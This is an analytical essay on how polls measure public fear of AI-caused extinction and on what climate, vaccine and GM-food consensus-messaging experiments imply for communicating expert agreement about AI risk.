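| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026, reported by The Pulse of NH | Whether the growth of AI brings a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% yes |

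Someone could use this table to show either that a large majority of Americans fear extinction or that very few do. Public opinion changed between 2023 and 2026, but polls taken within a few weeks of each other also disagree by 40 points, so much of the spread must come from differences in the questions.

Answers depend heavily on the time limit in the question. In the spring of 2023, 44% of Americans called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely when YouGov set no time limit. Rethink Priorities suggests that some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% called extinction at least moderately likely, and 9% did when it asked about the next 10 years. The time limit explains the drop from 22% to 9%, since nothing else changed, but it may not explain the entire drop from 44%, because "moderately likely" may sound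 stronger than "somewhat likely".

The strength of the claim matters just as much. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% expressed concern. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could truthfully do the same. Weeks later, Ipsos asked whether extinction was a high risk, and only 33% said it was. Far more Ipsos respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

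In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The widely reported majority of 63% depends on including those who chose "moderate". Without them, the total is 37%, close to the 33% in the October poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) introduces the result by reporting that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk", although more than half of them chose a stronger answer.

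Even two questions that both ask for a probability can give conflicting results. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that half of Americans would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15% or more. In Public First research published eleven months later, only 22% thought the chance was above 10%. Opinion may have shifted, but such a large drop seems unlikely because other polls showed no comparable fall. Rethink Priorities let respondents name any percentage, while Public First asked specifically about a superintelligence and compared AI with other possible causes of extinction, including climate change and asteroids. People may be less willing to give any one disaster a high number when they are considering several.

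In the same Public First research, 40% of respondents thought that a superintelligence, if built in the next thirty years, would be likely to try to destroy human civilisation. Respondents could hold this view and still think extinction unlikely, because they doubted that anyone would build such a system or expected its attempt to fail. Reporting only the 40% would give a very different impression of public opinion from reporting only the 22%.

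Some changes of wording hardly affect poll results. In 2023 YouGov worried that its first poll had pushed respondents towards alarm, because they had just read about fears of "profound risks" and the question assumed that AI could end humanity. When it removed both features and asked again, the results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned about AI ending the human race, 28% somewhat concerned, and 10% calling it impossible. Respondents' reaction to the idea seems not to have depended much on the preceding questions.

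Many people express concern when a pollster raises extinction but rarely think about it otherwise. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published as Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, reported that 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned the survival of humanity, while 50% thought first of everyday life, such as jobs. People who rarely think about extinction have probably not thought much about what researchers believe either, and might invent a number on the spot if a pollster asked.

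YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Concern among Americans as a whole has probably grown, but the growth came from liberals.

The September polls also covered smaller dangers, which are easy to confuse with extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but a respondent could have been thinking of harm such as a car accident. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

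### Why fear of extinction does not reveal perceived agreement

These polls are limited evidence of how the public sees experts. The Politico poll shows that many Americans agree with AI leaders who say their technology could destroy humanity, but not that they agree because of those leaders or know how many experts share the leaders' view. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented the result as a sign that most Americans believe the leaders when they say this.

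The fear can tell us about perceived agreement only if respondents knew about the warnings and thought them typical of AI experts. Most had probably heard something about them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But that news was about companies, and the pollsters did not ask the 69% whether they thought most researchers supported the calls, or whether they thought the researchers' reason was extinction, job losses or hacking.

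People can also fear AI without having heard from any expert. One woman in the Public First research explained her caution about AI by writing, "If you watched Terminator movie you wouldn't be asking such questions". Her answer doesn't show whether she knew what experts believe.

Knowing whether a person fears extinction does not settle what that person thinks about researchers. All four combinations make sense:

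| | Thinks many AI researchers fear extinction | Thinks few AI researchers fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Fears extinction** | "The people who build it are frightened, so I am too." | "They are reckless and cannot see the danger." |
| **Does not fear extinction** | "They are exaggerating to get attention." | "The experts are relaxed, so I am too." |

ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans conducted between 2023 and 2025 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents were more suspicious of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because many believed that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People who hold these views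 might well assume that AI researchers are not very worried, since worried researchers would presumably be more careful. If so, the public could become more afraid while believing that fewer experts share its fear.

People who doubt the danger can likewise believe that a large share of experts are worried about it. President Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes. A voter who agrees with him has evidently heard the warnings, and could believe that nearly all AI researchers are spreading them.

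Between 2023 and 2026, researchers' warnings reached liberals and conservatives through many of the same events, yet in the YouGov figures concern rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. Perhaps liberals came to believe that more experts were worried and conservatives did not. But the two groups may also have agreed about what experts think and differed in whether they trusted them, or they may have followed their own politicians. A poll of people's own concern can't distinguish between these explanations.

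Asking whether fears about AI are exaggerated is slightly more informative, because respondents then have to judge other people's warnings. In early November 2026, a poll asked 1,800 Russian adults this about the fear that AI could escape human control. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's report on the poll, *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 59% called the fear definitely or somewhat justified and 31% called it exaggerated. Older people were more likely to call the fear justified (68% of those over 60, compared with 49% of those under 30).

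The 31% figure is not directly comparable with the 43% of experts who told Field that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The experts appear more relaxed than the Russian public, but the Russians were judging loss of control and the experts were judging catastrophes, in different countries and at least a year apart. Even if the questions had matched exactly, the figures would have shown only that the two groups disagreed about AI. The Russians might still have guessed correctly that many experts find the fears overstated.

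### One guess and several consensus gaps

Suppose a poll respondent says that "40% of AI researchers are worried" about extinction from AI. Whether this is an overestimate depends on what "worried" means. The figures below come from the 2023 to 2025 surveys of researchers.

| What "worried" could mean | Expert agreement | Consensus gap for a guess of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Naming existential risk as their greatest worry about AI | 3% | +37 points |
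| Thinking extinction or similar disempowerment at least as likely as not | At most 32% | At least +8 points |
| Giving extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance | 38% to 51%, by wording | +2 to −11 points |
| Giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance | 58% | −18 points |
| Thinking society should give AI safety research higher priority | 70% | −30 points |
| Thinking AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% | −38 points |

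The upper limit of 32% comes from the mean of researchers' answers to the general question in October 2023, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives as 16.2%. The share who answered 50% or more would be largest if they all answered exactly 50% and everyone else answered zero, which gives 16.2 ÷ 50, or 32.4%. The true share must be lower because many of the others gave answers above zero.

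A respondent who answers 40% therefore overestimates how many researchers consider extinction likely but underestimates how many consider it worth taking seriously. If the benchmark is the 10% threshold, the answer falls within the range of results for different question wordings, so it is not an error.

Respondents can give a wrong answer even when they remember the news accurately. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* reported that 58% of AI researchers believe there is a 5% chance of human extinction or another catastrophic outcome, though the survey found that 58% gave at least a 5% chance. A reader might remember this as "58% of researchers are worried" and repeat the number to a pollster a year later. If the pollster compares it with the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance, the reader will appear to overestimate expert concern by 7 to 20 points.

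Answers also depend on which experts respondents have in mind. The same person could reasonably say 90% for AI safety researchers and 30% for everyone who publishes AI research. Recent news makes safety researchers easier to picture, because the warnings of September 2026 came from people such as Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic. The Straits Times reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%.

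A pollster can avoid most of these problems by specifying the claim, the group and the date in the question: "Out of 100 researchers who published at leading AI conferences last year, how many do you think would give human extinction from AI at least a 10% chance?" There is still no expert figure to compare the answers with, because the large surveys did not ask researchers about extinction alone. The question is also hard because it involves both a share of researchers and a percentage chance, and pollsters would have to check that respondents do not confuse the two.

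## How climate research tested messages about scientific agreement

Climate researchers have spent more than a decade measuring perceived agreement and trying to change it. They usually ask what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and the correct answer is at least 97%. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) asked 10,527 people this question in the summer of 2023. The average guess was about 85%, a consensus gap of −12 points, and country averages for the gap ranged from −8 in Germany to −21 in China. Most participants were unpaid volunteers, and 68% had a university degree, so the gap in the general public is probably wider. Estimates in recent surveys in six European countries ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland.

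People who underestimate scientific agreement on climate change are also less likely to believe in it, worry about it or support action against it. They may doubt climate change because they think scientists do, or they may already have doubts and assume that scientists share them. A survey can't separate these explanations, so researchers run experiments in which they show a consensus message to a random half of the participants and compare their answers with those of everyone else.

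### The gateway belief model

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist, and his colleagues proposed the gateway belief model in 2015 to explain what such a message does. According to the model, a person's views change in this order:

1. She reads that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate.
2. Her estimate of scientists' agreement rises, perhaps from 70% to 85%.
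3. She becomes a little more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and a little more worried.
4. She becomes slightly more supportive of public action.

Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the later changes depend on it. The model is based on the assumption that most people do not study the evidence themselves and rely on two rules of thumb. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) describes these as "experts can be trusted" and "consensus implies correctness". The message mentions no policy, so it can affect policy support only by changing the person's own beliefs and feelings, and its effect on policy support should be smaller than its effect on those.

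The American political strategist Frank Luntz had a similar idea much earlier. In 2002 he advised that the public's views on global warming would change if people came to believe the science was settled, so he recommended stressing the lack of scientific certainty.

### The model as two equations

The simplest version of the model has one step between the message and a person's own belief. Let *X* be 1 for participants who saw the message and 0 for the others. Let *M* be perceived agreement, in percentage points, and *Y* the person's own belief, on a scale from 1 to 7. Then

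*M* = *i*₁ + *a* × *X* + *e*₁

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c*′ × *X* + *b* × *M* + *e*₂

The terms *i*₁ and *i*₂ are starting levels, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for everything else that makes people's answers differ. The message raises perceived agreement by *a* points. Among people who saw the same thing, each extra point of perceived agreement goes with *b* more points of belief. The direct effect, *c*′, is whatever the message does to belief by any other route. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

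indirect effect = *a* × *b*

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*′

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 15, *b* = 0.01 and *c*′ = 0.02. The indirect effect is 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 points on the belief scale, and the total effect is 0.17. If each extra point of belief then adds 0.3 points of support for action, the 15-point correction of perceived agreement indirectly raises support by 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 points.

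Researchers randomly assign who sees the message, so *a* measures its effect on perceived agreement. But *b* is only a correlation between perceived agreement and belief, because perceived agreement isn't randomly assigned. Participants who read carefully, or who want to please the researchers, may raise both their estimate of agreement and their stated belief. That would make *b* positive even if perceived agreement had no influence on belief.

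### The founding experiments

The 2015 experiment tested the model on a national sample of Americans. Participants answered questions about climate change, either read the 97% message or did a neutral word-sorting task, and then answered the same questions again. Increases in perceived agreement went with increases in belief and worry, which went with greater support for action. Republicans raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats did. The team later acknowledged that the experimental and control groups were unbalanced, which weakens comparisons between them.

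To address this, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in two almost equal groups. To hide its purpose, they mixed the questions about global warming with others about drunk-driving laws and the Apple Watch, and led participants to believe that a computer had picked their statement at random from a large database of media claims. Participants also answered questions about a new Star Wars film before the second round.

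| What respondents judged | Change after the message | Change in the control group | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree (0–100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Whether global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Whether humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry about global warming (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Whether people should do more about it (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

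The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The message had a large effect on perceived agreement and much smaller effects on everything else, as the model predicts. The comparison with a control group is necessary because worry rose by 0.18 points even among people who only sorted words, compared with 0.28 points among people who saw the message.

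The message raised perceived agreement by 0.40 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of perceived agreement went with 0.22 standard deviations more belief that humans cause global warming. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09, the indirect effect that van der Linden and colleagues report. The indirect effect on support for action was 0.04. Changes in worry predicted changes in support more strongly than changes in either belief did.

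"Support for action" here refers only to whether participants said people should be doing more or less about global warming. They did not have to accept a tax or a law.

### The dispute over indirect effects

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape views of science, doubted that laboratory results would hold in the real world, where messages compete and people interpret them in line with their identities. He also questioned whether the 2015 findings mattered in practice for support for action, the model's last step. Later researchers cite his work as an example of a consensus message having an indirect effect but no total effect.

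The equations allow that combination. If *a* × *b* is 0.15 and *c*′ is −0.15, the total effect is zero. The message might persuade people through perceived agreement and irritate them in some other way. Or *b* might be only a correlation, in which case the positive indirect effect is not real. Either way, the message has not increased support for action.

Van der Linden and colleagues replied that psychologists often find an indirect effect without a total effect and have good theoretical reasons to expect it. By the time an effect reaches support for action, it may be too small for an ordinary study to detect. They conceded that a total effect would strengthen their case, and the 2019 experiment found a very small one (*d* = 0.09), which answers the objection that the message does nothing for support.

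*Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) tested a more realistic message on 1,048 Americans. One group read a news article about climate change making beer more expensive. A second group read the same article with two sentences about scientific agreement near the end. A third read only the 97% statement, and a control group answered the questions before reading anything.

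| Group | Perceived agreement | Belief in climate change (1–7) | Support for action (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80.9% | 5.04 | 5.34 |
| Article without the message | 80.9% | 5.13 | 5.52 |
| Article with the message | 84.6% | 5.16 | 5.52 |
| Statement alone | 86.1% | 5.08 | 5.37 |

Both versions of the message raised perceived scientific agreement by four to five points. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they believed in climate change, how much they expected it to affect them personally, or how much they supported action. Rode and colleagues concluded that people can update their view of what scientists believe without changing their own beliefs about the climate, and that a message with only that effect has few practical uses.

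Yet in a mediation analysis of the same data, the article with the message had a significant positive indirect effect on all three attitudes. A supporter of the gateway model could call the experiment a partial success, while Kahan could cite it as another example of the problem he objects to.

The experiment was too small to settle the matter. With about 260 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.25, but the 2019 effect on support was 0.09. Rode and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the later effects may often be too small to detect. Their participants also began with high estimates of agreement, which left little to correct.

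### Asking for an estimate first

In both of van der Linden's experiments, participants estimated scientific agreement before they read the message. Someone who has just answered "60%" and reads "97%" notices the mistake. Većkalov and colleagues used the same procedure, which they call "estimate and reveal", because it makes the message more effective. People who see the figure in a newspaper usually haven't guessed first.

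The preliminary question may also distort the results. Participants who answer the same question before and after a message can often guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. One experiment on climate change compared designs with and without preliminary questions. Without them, the messages had no significant total effect on climate attitudes. This fits the pattern in the studies by van der Linden and Rode, although those studies also differed in their participants and materials.

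Participants in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* read that scientists agree medicinal cannabis is effective against chronic pain. Answering questions beforehand changed how they responded to the messages, and many answers moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. In all three conditions, participants agreed less that cannabis was effective after reading the messages.

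Consensus messages seem to change perceived agreement even when participants aren't first asked to estimate it. In a vaccination experiment reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a consensus message changed perceived agreement by around 10 points whether or not participants had given an estimate first. The beer article also raised perceived agreement without asking for an estimate. Asking for an estimate first matters more for the later steps of the model, where the effects are so small that a slight influence from the study design could account for much of them.

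### What the largest studies found

A preregistered meta-analysis combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single consensus message had an average effect of *g* = 0.55 on perceived agreement and *g* = 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts (*g* is almost the same measure as *d*). Another meta-analysis, of many kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

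Most of the climate experiments took place in the United States, so Većkalov and colleagues tested the message in 27 countries. One group of 3,488 people read the usual statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group of 3,512 read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, so that seeing a high number could not alone explain any difference between the groups.

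The American results from 2019 look much stronger than the international ones partly because of how the effect sizes were calculated. Van der Linden and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of people's *changes*, which is small because most people barely changed their answers. The third column below uses the standard deviation of people's *answers* instead, which makes the American results easier to compare with the international study.

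| What respondents judged | United States, 2019: *d* as published | United States, 2019: *d* from the spread of answers | 27 countries, 2023: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Whether climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Whether humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

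On this scale, the two studies found nearly the same effects on everything except perceived agreement, where the Americans started with lower estimates and had more room to raise them. A consensus message reliably raises perceived agreement. It also makes people slightly more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and probably slightly more worried, although the margin of error for worry in the international study includes zero.

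Telling people about scientific agreement has either a tiny effect on their support for action or none. The data from the 27 countries weakly favour no effect, but even a study with 3,500 people in each group would often miss an effect of 0.05 (about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale). Detecting one that small reliably would take more than 6,000 people per group. Većkalov and colleagues argue that small effects on belief and worry can still matter, since the message is short and could reach millions of people, but they conclude that a single message is unlikely to change preferences on major policies.

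The team also couldn't test the order of the steps in the gateway model, because it had not measured most participants' beliefs beforehand. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools studies of the whole model. According to its subtitle, highlighting scientific consensus increases support for public action. Van der Linden co-wrote it with Jacob Rode, who led the beer experiment, and others. Combining studies makes a small indirect effect easier to detect, but it can't prove that the correlation between perceived agreement and belief is causal.

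The message may also have less effect where most people already accept the science. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reports two German studies in which people raised their estimates of scientific agreement but did not change their broader attitudes to climate change.

### The number in the message

*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with national samples of Americans. Participants gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a message with a number than after reading one without.

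Telling people what percentage of scientists agree can also lower their estimates of that agreement. Kerr and Wilson told some New Zealand psychology students that 97% of scientists agreed with a claim and others that only 63% did. The claims were that humans are changing the climate and that genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat.

| Message | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
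|---|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 92% |
| 63% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 67% |
| 97% of food scientists agree | 57% | 87% |
| 63% of food scientists agree | 64% | 64% |

The students shifted their estimates of scientific agreement towards the figure they read. A figure of 63% lowered perceived agreement about climate change, because the students had expected more, but made no difference for GM food, where it matched their expectations. A consensus message can therefore reduce perceived agreement even when most scientists accept the claim.

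Smaller amounts of dissent may matter too. Logemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people supported environmental policies less when they read that 80% of scientists agreed instead of 98%. In the 27-country study, another 3,527 people read the usual statement plus a second one, that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The second statement did not increase worry, support for action or people's own belief that there is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people. But participants had already guessed about 84% on average, so there was also very little misperception to correct.

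### Conservatives and people who distrust scientists

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people tend to accept or reject evidence based on their group's values. It predicts that a message about climate science could drive liberals and conservatives further apart. In 2019, van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite effect on perceived scientific agreement, which rose more among conservatives than among liberals. They suggest that conservatives can change their minds about what scientists think without giving up any part of their political identity.

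Another, simpler explanation is that conservatives had more to correct, because they started at 62% and liberals at 76%. In the international study, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists also raised their estimates more as a group because they had started lower. But if two people both started at 75%, the one on the left was likely to move further. The group averages may therefore hide political resistance.

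A few experiments have found that consensus messages backfire among conservatives. Some researchers attribute this to reactance, the annoyance people feel when they think somebody is pushing them towards an opinion. Rode (2022) points out that most studies of reactance did not report whether the annoyance changed anyone's attitudes to climate change. One study found a negative indirect effect on policy support, but the total effect is unknown. Rode and two colleagues checked their earlier meta-analysis and found no evidence that consensus messages backfire.

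### Vaccines and genetically modified food

Some of the strongest results come from research on vaccination. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, published in 2015, compares 163 people who read a consensus message with 43 who did not. Perceived agreement was 90% in the message group and 84% in the control group (*d* = 0.60). People who read the message were also less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism (*d* = 0.55) and more supportive of vaccination (*d* = 0.44). These effects on people's own views are several times as large as those in the climate studies, but they are imprecise because the control group had only 43 people.

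The later experiment that raised perceived agreement by around 10 points found, in the words of its title, "strong correlational but no causal evidence" that perceived agreement affects support for vaccination. Participants who thought more scientists agreed also tended to support vaccines, but changing that belief did not reliably change their support, which means *b* in the equations was weak.

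Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large field study in the Czech Republic, where people who learned how widely experts trusted the COVID-19 vaccines became more likely to get vaccinated. This outcome is a behavior, whereas most consensus experiments measure only what people say. But vaccination is a personal decision, and doctors are the obvious people to consult about it, so the result may not extend to support for a national policy.

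People's estimates of scientific agreement start lower for GM food than for climate change and are easier to move. Kerr and Wilson's 97% message raised estimates by 30 points for GM food, compared with 13 for climate change. It also had a positive indirect effect on students' own belief that GM food is safe. But two earlier studies that Kerr and Wilson review found that a 90% message raised perceived agreement without changing beliefs overall. The indirect effect in those studies was weaker among people who already disliked GM food.

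Explaining what "scientific consensus" means may help correct mistaken beliefs. Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change* describes experiments in which people learned the term's meaning and then read what most scientists had concluded. This corrected misperceptions about GM food but was less effective for climate change. Many people have already heard about the climate consensus, and those who still reject it may have other reasons.

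### What the message implies about scientists

A statement about agreement can also change people's opinion of the scientists. People who learn that 97% of climate scientists reached the same conclusion may see those scientists as more competent and trust them more. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues studied this in *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans. The perceived credibility of climate scientists accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change.

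This complicates the gateway model, which does not include credibility as a separate variable. If people who raise their estimate of agreement also come to trust scientists more, a two-equation analysis will attribute some of the effect of trust to perceived agreement. The message would be just as effective, but less of its effect would come through perceived agreement than the analysis suggests.

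### Messages that lower perceived agreement

If perceived agreement is a gateway to other beliefs about climate change, misinformation that lowers it should affect those beliefs too. Logemann and colleagues tested this by reanalysing two American experiments. In both, some participants saw the Oregon Petition, a discredited document claiming that 31,487 American scientists deny human-caused climate change. The petition is an expert statement, not a survey, but participants still drew conclusions from it about how far scientists agree.

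In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants had read the 97% message a week earlier. Those who then saw the petition estimated scientific agreement at 83%, compared with 90% among the rest. In the larger experiment, with 755 participants, those who saw the petition estimated it at 63%, compared with 72% among those who solved a word puzzle. The petition also reduced support for action there, from 5.44 to 5.24 on the seven-point scale. This 0.20-point drop was more than twice the 0.08-point rise that the consensus message produced in 2019, although the participants and circumstances differed.

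Lower perceived agreement accounted for only about a third of the fall in support. The effects also did not follow the order the model predicts. In the larger experiment, people who lowered their estimate of agreement also lowered their support for action, but they did not become significantly less convinced or worried about climate change. Several of the missing links appeared when these data were combined with those from a third study. Logemann and colleagues suggest that false information may work differently from a true consensus message, or that liberals, who were overrepresented in both experiments, hold firmer views about the climate.

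As Kahan had objected, people outside the laboratory often see both kinds of message. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, which first reported the larger experiment, shows that the petition largely cancelled the benefit of the 97% message when participants saw the two together. Adding a warning about such misinformation to the consensus message preserved up to two-thirds of the benefit.

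## Experiments on expert statements and AI risk

An expert's warning may make a reader more worried about AI because the reader trusts the expert, concludes that many experts agree, or finds the argument convincing. To find out which, researchers have to change one feature of the message and keep the rest the same. The table gives an invented example for each feature.

| What the researchers change | What one group reads | What the other group reads |
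|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A computer scientist warns that people could lose control of advanced AI | A journalist gives the same warning in the same words |
| How many experts agree | The scientist's warning, plus the share of AI researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance | The scientist's warning without the figure |
| What the speaker argues | The scientist warns about losing control of AI | The scientist warns about unemployment |

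Few experiments on AI have tested a consensus message. Most have varied the argument instead, and several changed two features at once, so their results can't show which one mattered.

### Messages about how many experts agree

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (Science Communication, February 2026) applied the gateway belief model to AI that benefits society. People whom the messages led to perceive more agreement among scientists also held more favourable beliefs and felt more hope, which in turn were associated with greater support for AI research and greater willingness to raise awareness. Hope plays the role here that worry plays in the climate studies. The message worked more through beliefs among participants who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who were confident that they could.

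*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes these gains in support as indirect effects. Kahan's objection to the climate studies therefore applies here, since a message can have a positive indirect effect without raising support overall. The experiments also did not test extinction risk. Learning that scientists agree about AI's benefits gives people a reason to feel hopeful, but learning that many researchers fear extinction might frighten them or lead them to decide that the researchers are exaggerating.

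No well-known experiment seems to have told people what share of AI researchers fear extinction and then measured their own concern. The results could be harder to interpret than those of experiments telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. Almost nobody guesses higher than 97%, so the climate message can hardly lower anyone's estimate. But between 38% and 51% of AI researchers give extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so participants who had guessed 20% would raise their estimates and those who had guessed 80% would lower theirs. The average estimate might then barely change, even if the message had changed people's minds.

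### How pollsters described the pause letter

Some of the earliest evidence on expert statements about AI comes from polls about the pause letter. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes. *New survey*, an early online summary of the result, cautioned that mentioning the leaders and their fears may have influenced the answers.

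YouGov had the same concern, so it repeated the question, giving each of three groups of respondents a different version. Rethink Priorities asked its own version later that month.

| Poll (April 2023) | What the question mentioned | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears | 69% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing about the letter | 58% |
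| YouGov, second poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears | 61% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter, plus a short statement of opposition | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders, plus other leaders who disagreed | 51% |

Rethink Priorities chose its wording to avoid pushing respondents towards the answer they thought the pollster wanted. Support for a pause was ten points lower, at 51% rather than 61%, in the poll that told Americans that fewer leaders wanted one and that others objected. But the two organisations' polls differed in too many other ways to show that this information caused the gap.

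When YouGov added a statement of opposition to its own question, support fell by only one point. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 20% of respondents were neutral and another 4% said they didn't know. Some of the neutral group might have chosen a side if the question had no middle option. Among respondents who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll (51 ÷ 76) and 74% in YouGov's version with a statement of opposition (60 ÷ 81), a gap of seven points. Differences between the samples could explain the remaining gap, because Rethink Priorities recruited people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and adjusted the results to match the US population.

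YouGov's question about the 1,000 leaders drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, so results can differ by eight points even with the same pollster and the same wording. That difference is almost as large as the gap that someone might attribute to the word "some".

The best comparison is between the versions in YouGov's second poll, since the same pollster asked them at the same time. Support was three points higher among people who read about the 1,000 leaders than among people whose version didn't mention the letter. If each group had 1,000 people, chance could easily produce a difference of up to four points. Even if the increase was real, it may have come from the reason the leaders gave ("profound risks") and not from the leaders themselves. But the letter had been in the news for weeks, so some people whose version didn't mention it probably knew of it anyway, which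 would make its influence look smaller than it was.

None of these polls tested a consensus message, because the questions gave at most the number of signatories, not the share of experts who agreed. Also, many technology leaders are not AI experts.

### Scientists and journalists

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source and the argument separately. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text describing either how AI can save energy or how much energy it uses. For each argument, one group's text was attributed to a scientist and the other's to a news outlet. The fifth group, a control, read nothing.

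Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how much each other group's average differed from it.

| Argument | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The argument changed people's ratings by about 50 points, while the speaker changed them by two at most. Reading about AI's energy use also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies, by about five points on a similar scale. Brodeur and colleagues compared the scientist with the news outlet on many outcomes and found only one statistically significant difference. People were somewhat keener on an AI-enabled fridge when a scientist had described the benefits. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due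 to chance.

This is the strongest evidence that the speaker matters little, but it has two limitations. Participants in all four groups read scientists' findings, either directly or through a news outlet, so the experiment did not compare a scientist with somebody who had no scientific support, such as a celebrity or a worried neighbour. It could also have missed a small difference. With about 430 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.19, which is larger than the effects of climate consensus messages on people's own beliefs.

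The messenger's influence may also depend on the subject. Engineers can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, so readers may accept the figure whoever reports it. They might pay more attention to who is estimating the chance of extinction, because nobody can measure it. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. It also found that what the message said mattered and who delivered it did not, but heating is an even more familiar subject.

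The texts about energy use also made people about ten points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, even though the texts discussed electricity and carbon emissions rather than threats to humanity as a whole. A message about one harm can evidently change people's general feelings about AI. If participants in another study report more worry about humanity's future after reading about extinction, some of that increase may come from a similar change of mood.

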